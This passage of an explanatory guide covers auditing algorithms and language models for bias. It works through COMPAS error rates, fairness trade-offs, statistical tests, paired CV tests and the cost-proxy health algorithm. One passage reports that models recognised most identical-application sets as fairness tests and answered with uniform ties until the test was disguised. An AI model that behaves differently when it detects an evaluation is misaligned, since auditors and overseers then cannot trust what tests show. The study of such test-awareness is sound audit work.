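COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. It treated scores of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

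| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. The tool's maker, Northpointe (later equivant), replied that its precision was roughly equal for both groups, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Other researchers found the scores well calibrated by race. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

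ProPublica and Northpointe both counted the same 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged but police did not rearrest. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37%. For white defendants, the same calculations give 23% and 41%. The first rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it estimates their chance of being flagged anyway, while a judge looking at a flag needs the second, which estimates the chance that the flag is wrong.

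The base rates in these data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so Chouldechova's identity applies. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. Chouldechova also found a large gap at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the threshold that some critics said ProPublica had set too low.

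*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting this cuts the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and lowers precision. It hardly changes the error rates, which were ProPublica's main figures, because auditors calculate the false positive rate only among people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only among those who did.

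Han and colleagues studied when police rearrested defendants, rather than whether they did so within two years. They followed 8,690 of the defendants from release until police rearrested them, they went back into custody for another reason, or the records ended. Within each of the tool's three risk bands, they compared the shares of Black and white defendants who had avoided arrest at each point. They found no significant difference in the medium and high bands, though the high band contained only 396 white defendants, so a modest gap would have been hard to detect. In the low band, police rearrested a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants. This gap became detectable after about nine months, reached up to 6.5 percentage points, and persisted among people with identical scores.

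This weakens Northpointe's defence, because equal precision concerns only the people whom a model flags. ProPublica's counts already hinted at the problem. Among defendants who were not flagged, police rearrested 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants. By calibration, low scores understated Black defendants' risk of arrest relative to white defendants', the opposite of what ProPublica's complaint would suggest. Han and colleagues think unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap, which a study that stopped at six months would have missed. They think differences in policing may also contribute.

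### Choosing a measure by the harm

No realistic model can satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ, so auditors have to decide which one matters most. As with the benefit claims, that depends on what happens to a person who is flagged.

Where a flag leads to punishment, investigation or detention, the false positive rate should come first. Chouldechova shows how directly it translates into harm. Suppose a flag raises a sentence from a minimum to a maximum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then

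(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a COMPAS flag added a year in custody, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about eleven weeks more on average than white defendants.

Where a flag brings help, the false negative rate matters more. US federal probation officers use a different risk tool to decide who needs support to avoid reoffending. If Broward County used the same COMPAS scores to allocate places on a job-training scheme, white defendants, rather than Black defendants, would have the stronger complaint. The scheme would miss 48% of the white defendants who went on to reoffend, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who did.

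Missed cases also harm victims. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. That may be a reason to lower the threshold for everyone, but it does not make unequal false positive rates less important, because false alarms harm defendants rather than victims.

If operators see the score itself and treat it as a probability, the auditor should also check calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently. COMPAS scores had different meanings for women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would have overestimated women's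 risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

When past labels are unreliable, selection rates may be the best evidence. If a hiring model is trained on managers' ratings of former staff, equal error rates mean only that its predictions match those ratings equally often for each group. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates, or demographic parity, well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

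Auditors can report several measures with little extra work, since most come from the same table of counts. But they should name the deciding measure before they see the results, so that a vendor can't pick whichever one its product passes.

### What does fairness cost?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that equalising these rates can make the public less safe. They consider a court that wants to prevent violent crime without detaining more people than necessary. If the court treats detaining one person as equal in harm to some fraction of a violent crime, detention is worthwhile whenever a defendant's risk of violent crime is at least that fraction. The best rule is therefore a single risk threshold for everyone. Equalising detention rates or false positive rates almost always requires a different threshold for each race, so the court would have to release some high-risk defendants from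 one group and detain lower-risk ones from another.

To estimate the downside, they built their own risk model from the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants, leaving out race. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The table gives the results relative to a single threshold. "Low-risk" people are those the single threshold would have released.

| What the rule equalises | Increase in violent crime | Low-risk share of detainees |
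|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| False positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Detention rates among people with similar prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues still see a strong case for it, because it treats equally risky people alike and because US courts would probably subject race-specific thresholds to their strictest form of review. They suggest reducing the harm in other ways, for example by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone or replacing jail with supervision in the community.

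Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this kind of calculation measures the wrong thing. Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that becomes less accurate at predicting arrests may be just as accurate at predicting crime, or even more so. They also cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that a task almost always has several equally accurate models, so developers may be able to find one with smaller disparities without losing accuracy.

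An earlier study of US mortgage applications, which Khern-am-nuai co-wrote, shows the point about labels more clearly. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by about 3 points. But the model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so "accuracy" meant agreement with those lenders, and the drop does not show how many of the additional borrowers would have failed to repay.

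Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own 2026 experiment on the Broward County data is less persuasive. They trained one model without a fairness constraint and another with an equalized odds constraint, then checked both models' predictions for 1,244 people against whether those people were later arrested. Based on their counts, overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.5% to 75.9%, but the constrained model flagged 219 people instead of 431. Wrong flags fell from 141 to 39, while missed reoffenders rose from 151 to 261. A version with a demographic parity constraint flagged only 23 people. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of choosing different people with the effect of flagging far fewer, whereas Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed, so their estimates isolate the first effect.

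The argument about labels does not depend on this experiment, but it is stronger for some offences than for others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of drug users in the US and 29% of people arrested for drug offences. Violent crime is harder to judge. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose it partly because they consider arrests for violence less prone to bias, and they cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested matched victims' reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite other studies to argue that these arrests are skewed too.

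They accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but they say it does not reduce safety as long as it shifts predictions by no more than the bias in the arrest data. Nobody has a complete record of crimes that did not lead to an arrest, so nobody can measure that bias precisely. The 9% increase is therefore best read as an estimate of additional arrests for violence, and how much additional violence it represents depends on how evenly police make those arrests.

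## How do auditors test a model's outputs for bias?

After choosing the groups and the deciding measure, auditors need outputs to test. They can use outputs the system has already produced for real people, submit matched cases of their own, or give the model questions with known answers. In each case, they also have to work out whether chance could have produced any disparity they find.

### Comparing recorded outputs

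An auditor with decision records takes every case from a set period, sorts the cases by group, calculates the chosen rate for each group and compares the results. If the records include later outcomes, the auditor can also compare error rates, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes how outsiders can sometimes test a system without its owner's help. Eticas could not get the database behind VioGén, the Spanish system that estimates how much danger a victim of gender-based violence is in, so it used a public record of homicide victims. An auditor can use such a record to find women whose danger the system underestimated, but not to measure how often it overestimated danger.

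Recorded outputs have the advantage of coming from real people and real use, but, as with the loan prices, the groups may differ in relevant ways. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two language models score 200 anonymised job interviews, half from India and half from the UK and Ireland. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including how employable the person seemed, even after the researchers allowed for features such as sentence length and vocabulary. But the Indian interviewees were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the others were 30 or older. The models may have penalised an Indian way of speaking, or the younger group may have had less experience to talk about.

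### Could chance explain the gap?

Suppose a tool recommends 152 of 400 men (38%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The impact ratio is 0.79, just under four-fifths. The two-proportion z-test measures how surprising such a gap would be if the tool had the same underlying rate for both groups. The auditor works out the rate for everyone together, p, which here is 272/800 or 34%, and divides the gap by the typical size of a gap that chance produces:

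z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = 0.08 / 0.0335 = 2.39

Chance alone would produce a z of at least 2.39 in either direction about 1.7% of the time, which is the p-value. A result is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z beyond 1.96 in either direction. If the tool had assessed only 100 men and 100 women, with each group's rate unchanged, the impact ratio would still be 0.79, but z would be 1.19 and the p-value 23%.

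A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 400 people in each group, the interval runs from 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points in men's favour. With 100, it runs from 5 points in women's favour to 21 points in men's. The smaller audit does not show that the tool is unbiased, because its interval includes a very large disparity. In very large samples, even a small disparity can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 4.5, although the impact ratio is 0.98.

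Auditors can avoid an inconclusive result by working out the sample they need in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a given gap at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the gap between two groups' rates roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Detecting a gap between 38% and 30% takes about 550 people per group, while one between 50% and 48% takes about 9,800.

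Intersecting groups rarely have that many members. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of a large applicant pool but only 15 of the 50 older migrant women in it (30%). The confidence interval for the women's rate runs from 17% to 43%, so their impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.07. The auditor can add more months of records, or use a statistical model that also uses data from related groups. Such a model makes the estimate steadier but pulls an unusual group's estimate towards the average, which can hide the bias the auditor is looking for. If neither option is possible, reporting the interval is better than leaving the group out.

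### When pooling hides a disparity

Auditors may want to combine jobs to get a larger sample. Suppose a tool assesses 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Job 2 | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule, and the pooled gap is not statistically significant (z = 1.0). But for job 2 alone, the ratio is far below four-fifths and the gap is significant (z = 2.9). The tool's preference for Black applicants in job 1 does not help those it rejected for job 2.

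Pooling jobs can also create a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of both Black and white applicants for one job and 20% of both for another. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants apply for the more selective job, and the rest apply for the other, the pooled rates are 28% and 52%, a ratio of 0.54. Auditors should therefore test each job separately as well as testing the pooled data, even though this means smaller samples and more tests.

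### When nobody recorded the groups

All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not record this. The simplest remedy is to ask people on the application form. Some will decline, and people who expect discrimination may be the most likely to decline. If the tool also rejects them more often, the audit will understate the disparity.

An auditor can instead survey a sample of people after the decision and promise to keep their answers from the employer. People may answer more frankly, but fewer may reply, since rejected applicants have little reason to help the company that rejected them. If rejected members of one group are less likely to reply than rejected members of another, the survey will distort the gap between the two groups.

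When people haven't reported their group membership, auditors infer it from names and addresses. A surname alone may reveal little. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, put the surname Williams on every CV in an experiment because 47.68% of Americans with that name are Black and 45.75% are white. An address can make the estimate more certain. If a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a particular neighbourhood, the odds that a Williams there is Black rather than white rise from about even to about four to one, so the auditor would estimate a roughly 80% chance that the person is Black.

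Mislabelling usually makes disparities look smaller. With two groups of equal size and a true gap of 10 percentage points, random errors in 20% of the labels would shrink the measured gap to 6 points. Real errors also follow patterns. This method tends to label Black people in mostly white suburbs as white. They may be better off than other Black applicants, so the comparison partly measures where people live. Names and addresses are also no use for identifying most disabilities or sexual orientation.

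### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor chooses the cases and therefore knows which group each one signals. For a language model that screens CVs, the auditor would:

1. take a real CV or write a realistic one;
2. copy it, changing only a signal of group membership such as the name;
3. submit both versions to the live system, or to a copy with the same model, instructions and settings;
4. compare the outputs within each pair;
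5. submit some versions twice, to see how often the output changes when the input does not.

A test on a live hiring system includes the filters and thresholds that real applicants face, but it may send the employer many fictitious applications. A copy of the system is easier to query thousands of times, though the results apply to the real system only if the copy matches it.

Auditors often submit each request only once, although language models can give different answers to identical requests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns. If changing a patient's race also changed 8.7% of actions, that would not be evidence of bias.

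For yes-or-no outputs, the analysis uses only the pairs in which the two versions got different answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. McNemar's test compares these two counts, b and c:

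χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 = 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap itself is 510 out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

An audit may contain less evidence than its number of pairs suggests. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each of about 6,000 job adverts, and a model may treat all four similarly because of something in the advert. They therefore recalculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole adverts instead of single pairs, and their main findings did not change.

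### What CV tests have found

Wilson and Caliskan studied an older kind of screening, in which a model turns each CV and job description into a list of numbers and selects the CVs closest to the job. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test, which separate tests of race and gender would have obscured. However, to reflect the US population, they chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Some of the gap may therefore come from how common the names were, not from the race they suggested.

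Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white and male names, but none of the 13 newer chat models they tested, all released since 2024, significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs. Each CV had a man's and a woman's version, with the same work history, education and skills but different names, titles, pronouns and descriptions. For example, one CV described the woman as an "understanding" professional and the man as a "technical" one. All five models gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

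The researchers varied the name and the wording independently in 300 of the CVs to separate their effects. Male-coded wording raised the estimates in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised them in only four of the eight, where they accounted for between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed everything at once would have attributed the effect to the candidate's gender, when it came largely from adjectives.

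The wording of the job advert can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models whose developers publish their parameters, so any employer can run them. They stated each candidate's race outright and asked the models to rate from 1 to 10 how well the candidate matched a job. One version of each advert stressed equal opportunity, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit".

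| Candidate's stated race | Equal-opportunity advert | Cultural-fit advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops as a penalty on candidates who are not white. But white candidates had the lowest average score with both adverts, so the cultural-fit wording mostly removed an advantage that the other candidates had. The model from the French company Mistral was an exception, scoring other candidates 1.27 points below white ones with the cultural-fit adverts.

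Women scored 6.72 with adverts that used words such as "competitive" and 7.53 with adverts that used words such as "collaborative", a significant difference. Men's scores rose from 6.85 to 7.11, which was not significant. But the researchers tested women and men separately, so their tests do not establish that the two changes differed. With the competitive adverts, women scored only 0.13 points below men. The models were also small, and short profiles with an explicit race or gender probably exaggerate effects compared with full CVs. Still, an employer who tests a model with one advert cannot assume that the result holds for another.

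### When the test creates the result

Some disparities come from the way auditors ask the question. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare pairs of CVs that were identical except for a passage about activities and interests. When the researchers forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first, and a comparison of minority candidates with Anglo-Australian ones gave an impact ratio of 0.39. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared.

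Equal rankings don't prove that a model is fair, because the model may recognise the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models sets of four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, and the models ranked them equal every time. The models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as fairness or bias tests.

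To disguise the test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each position in the list. The models then identified only 2% of the sets as fairness tests and no longer gave ties. The researchers still found no significant racial disparity in hiring, lending or medical triage. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any racial effect they measured.

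Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions, Black candidates seemed to do much worse, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in that part of the experiment were attached to different applications. When they compared matching applications, the difference was 0.01.

### What a name swap leaves out

A name is a weak signal of group membership, and it can also suggest class, age or nationality. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and treats them as signals, not as anyone's actual identity. Using many names keeps one unusual name from deciding the result, but the test still covers only the model's response to what a name conveys.

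Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four signals that a user was Black or white: a name, an explicit label, a dialect and earlier conversations. They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. With the same type of signal, the models' responses to Black and white users were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). Different signals for the same group produced less similar responses (0.66). When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users with some signals and white users with others. An audit that used only names would have found little difference between the groups.

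A CV can still reveal a candidate's background after the name is removed. Chen and Xiao's models could identify the background that a nameless CV was meant to suggest in about 76% of cases, using only the passage about activities and interests. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), gender was still easy to infer from anonymised German CVs written by language models, but ethnicity was not. In Chen and Xiao's study, however, the suggested background changed suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

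A paired test also misses the effects of group membership on the rest of the CV, which counterfactual fairness is meant to capture. Suppose a model marks down career breaks. It will give Emily and Ryan the same score if both took two years off, so it passes the test. But if women take more career breaks than men, the model will reject more women. Similarly, when Rao and colleagues changed the names in Indian interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region, scores did not change significantly, so the names could not explain why Indian transcripts as a whole scored lower. Auditors need recorded outputs to find such disparities, and then have to decide whether the feature behind them is relevant to the job.

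### Many tests at once

Each extra test raises the risk of false alarms, as in the search for unlisted groups. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on pain cases, changing the patients' race and sex, and made 1,386 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 69 of these would be expected to come out significant by chance alone.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This limits the risk of even one false alarm, but it misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead aims to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the disparities the auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k, out of m tests, with

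(k / m) × 0.05

The auditor finds the last result in the ranking whose p-value is at or below this limit, and reports it and every result ranked above it.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections give different results for the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested for racial bias. Ten models had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni lowers the limit to 0.05/14, or 0.0036, for every model, which leaves eight. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and raises the limit with each rank, which leaves nine. Grok 4.1 Fast, ranked ninth, stays because its p-value of 0.019 is below its limit of 0.032. Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked tenth, drops out because its p-value of 0.041 is above its limit of 0.036. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an auditor looking for leads to follow up, while Bonferroni makes more sense when a single false accusation would do serious harm.

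None of Young and Matthews's 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and neither were any of the 36 main comparisons in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. To show that the groups fared equally, though, an auditor needs more than a lack of significant differences. The auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and check that the whole confidence interval falls inside that limit. Young and Matthews could do this for pain ratings, where every difference was within one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in their first experiment.

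Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method's sensitivity by planting artificial disparities in the data. The method recovered large disparities well, measuring a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but not a penalty that large in lending or triage.

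### Benchmarks and system cards

Auditors can also use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They pick one that covers the relevant groups, run the model on every question, and check both how often it is wrong and whether its mistakes follow stereotypes. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, for instance, uses questions about short stories involving people from different groups. A story might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old joining a computing course, followed by a question about who struggled. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Another version would include the fact that the 25-year-old struggled, to test whether the model ignores evidence that contradicts a stereotype.

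Benchmarks take little work to run, and anyone can repeat them on a new model. But developers can train on published questions, and a model that has learned to answer "not enough information" may still rank candidates differently by demographic group. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in advice on salary negotiations.

Questions about opinions have no correct answer, so auditors need another way to distinguish bias from a tendency to agree with everything. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed with a statement and with its mirror image, for example that men make better managers and that women do. Agreement scores +1 and disagreement −1, or +2 and −2 for strong views, and the researchers reverse the sign for the mirrored statement. A model that agrees with everything therefore averages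 zero instead of appearing biased. All ten models favoured female managers and older workers. They also rejected the statements they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed the opposite ones, which a single version of each question would not have shown.

AI companies report benchmark results in system cards, which describe a model's tests when it is released. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has three tests in its section on bias and integrity: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering and election integrity. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains the political test, which checks whether the model treats opposing viewpoints, rather than different groups of people, with equal depth, engagement and quality.

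None of the three assesses whether an employer's CV screener or a hospital's triage assistant built on the model treats groups differently. The developer could hardly test every use, because the customer writes the instructions and sets the threshold. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that nobody yet understands well how development choices affect a model's fairness in use, and that the companies deploying it should run their own rigorous evaluations. Young and Matthews's results support this, since the same reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A test of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another.

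### Few queries and dishonest answers

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query or work within a limit. Active auditing reduces the number of queries needed by using the answers so far to choose the next one. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone above a certain income, and the auditor wants to know whether the cut-off is the same for women and men. With 100 possible cut-offs, testing every income would take up to 100 queries per group. An auditor who starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time needs no more than seven per group.

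Real models have far more than one input, which makes choosing queries harder. An auditor can reconstruct the whole model from its answers and measure the copy, but the copy is close to a stolen product. Sampling cases and comparing the groups directly can take many queries and does not show where the disparity arises. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose querying only for comparisons between groups. Their method estimates the largest gap in average outputs and identifies the kinds of cases in which it is widest, without reconstructing the full model.

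They also consider an owner who watches the audit and alters answers to hide a disparity. Their method can still work if the owner corrupts each comparison with a probability below one half, but it needs extra queries. An owner who recognises the auditor and swaps in a fairer model for the whole audit would break that assumption. Eticas warns that platforms may also mislead auditors unintentionally, by flagging scripted accounts as suspicious and showing them results that real users would not get.

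Auditors can make it harder for a company to cheat by testing unannounced from ordinary accounts, or by collecting results donated by real users. If they have access to decision records, they can also resubmit a random sample of past cases and compare the new outputs with the recorded ones. Differences beyond the model's normal variation would suggest that the company had since changed the system or had given the auditor a different one.

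## How can an accurate model still be biased?

To count a model's errors, an auditor compares its outputs with recorded outcomes, called labels. If the labels are biased against a group, a model that matches them perfectly will still show no errors. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that 50 of each could do well, but managers rate 50 men and only 30 women as suitable. A model that reproduces these ratings exactly has false positive and false negative rates of zero for both groups, yet it rejects at least 20 women who could do the job well. The model selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, but an auditor who trusted the ratings would conclude that the men were better candidates.

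### A model that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that helps hospitals choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital they examined, the software automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. Doctors received information about anyone above the 55th and decided whether the programme would help them.

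The researchers had the software's inputs, scores and target variable, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have found little wrong.

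The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions depends partly on who gets a diagnosis, so the researchers repeated the comparison with blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

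Differences in spending explained the discrepancy. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes, such as poor transport, competing demands from work or childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because of this spending gap, accurate predictions of cost underestimated Black patients' needs.

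To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one was trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

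| Target | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model predicted the other models' targets reasonably well, so overall accuracy gave little indication of how much the choice of target would affect Black patients. The best of the three fell well short of the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

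The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

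Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

Predicting cost made some sense, because the programme was partly meant to save money. Need is also an imperfect stand-in for who would benefit most from extra help, which is what the hospital really wanted to know. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without that help, so the researchers followed the health systems in assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most.

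### Three faults in recorded outcomes

The hospital's software used a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. An imperfect proxy can favour one group when the gap between it and the real target differs between groups, as it does when arrests stand in for crime and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A gap that is proportionally the same for everyone does not have this effect. If every patient cost 20% less than their needs warranted, for example, the ranking would stay the same.

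In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide based on their work with hospitals, insurers and other organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report that bias arises far more often from predicting the wrong thing than from predicting the right thing poorly. For example, clinics predict which patients will miss appointments, but their records don't separate people who chose not to come from people who couldn't get there. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a fraud model at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that learned from whether a benefit claim contained an inaccuracy, whether fraudulent or an honest mistake. Flagging a claimant who had struggled with the forms could therefore count as a correct prediction of fraud.

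Labels can also reflect past human judgments. Coston cites a recruiting model at Amazon that penalised applications from graduates of women's colleges, and a model at St George's Medical School in London that learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Medical labels have the same problem when doctors underdiagnose a group, because sick patients without a diagnosis are labelled healthy.

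*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained on biased decisions inherits more of the bias when its inputs reveal group membership. But removing race from the inputs may not help much. The cost software did not use race as an input, but patients' past spending still reflected their unequal access to care.

The third fault, selective labels, arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. A court can find out whether a released defendant reoffends, but not what a detained defendant would have done. Lenders cannot see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, nor can employers see how rejected candidates would have performed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests of lending models on approved applicants misrepresented the models'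 accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Filling in missing data with a convenient assumption can hide the people most in need. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues describe how models meant to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar are commonly trained as if patients without a test result had low blood sugar. Some of those patients have no result because they have trouble seeing a doctor.

### What can an auditor check?

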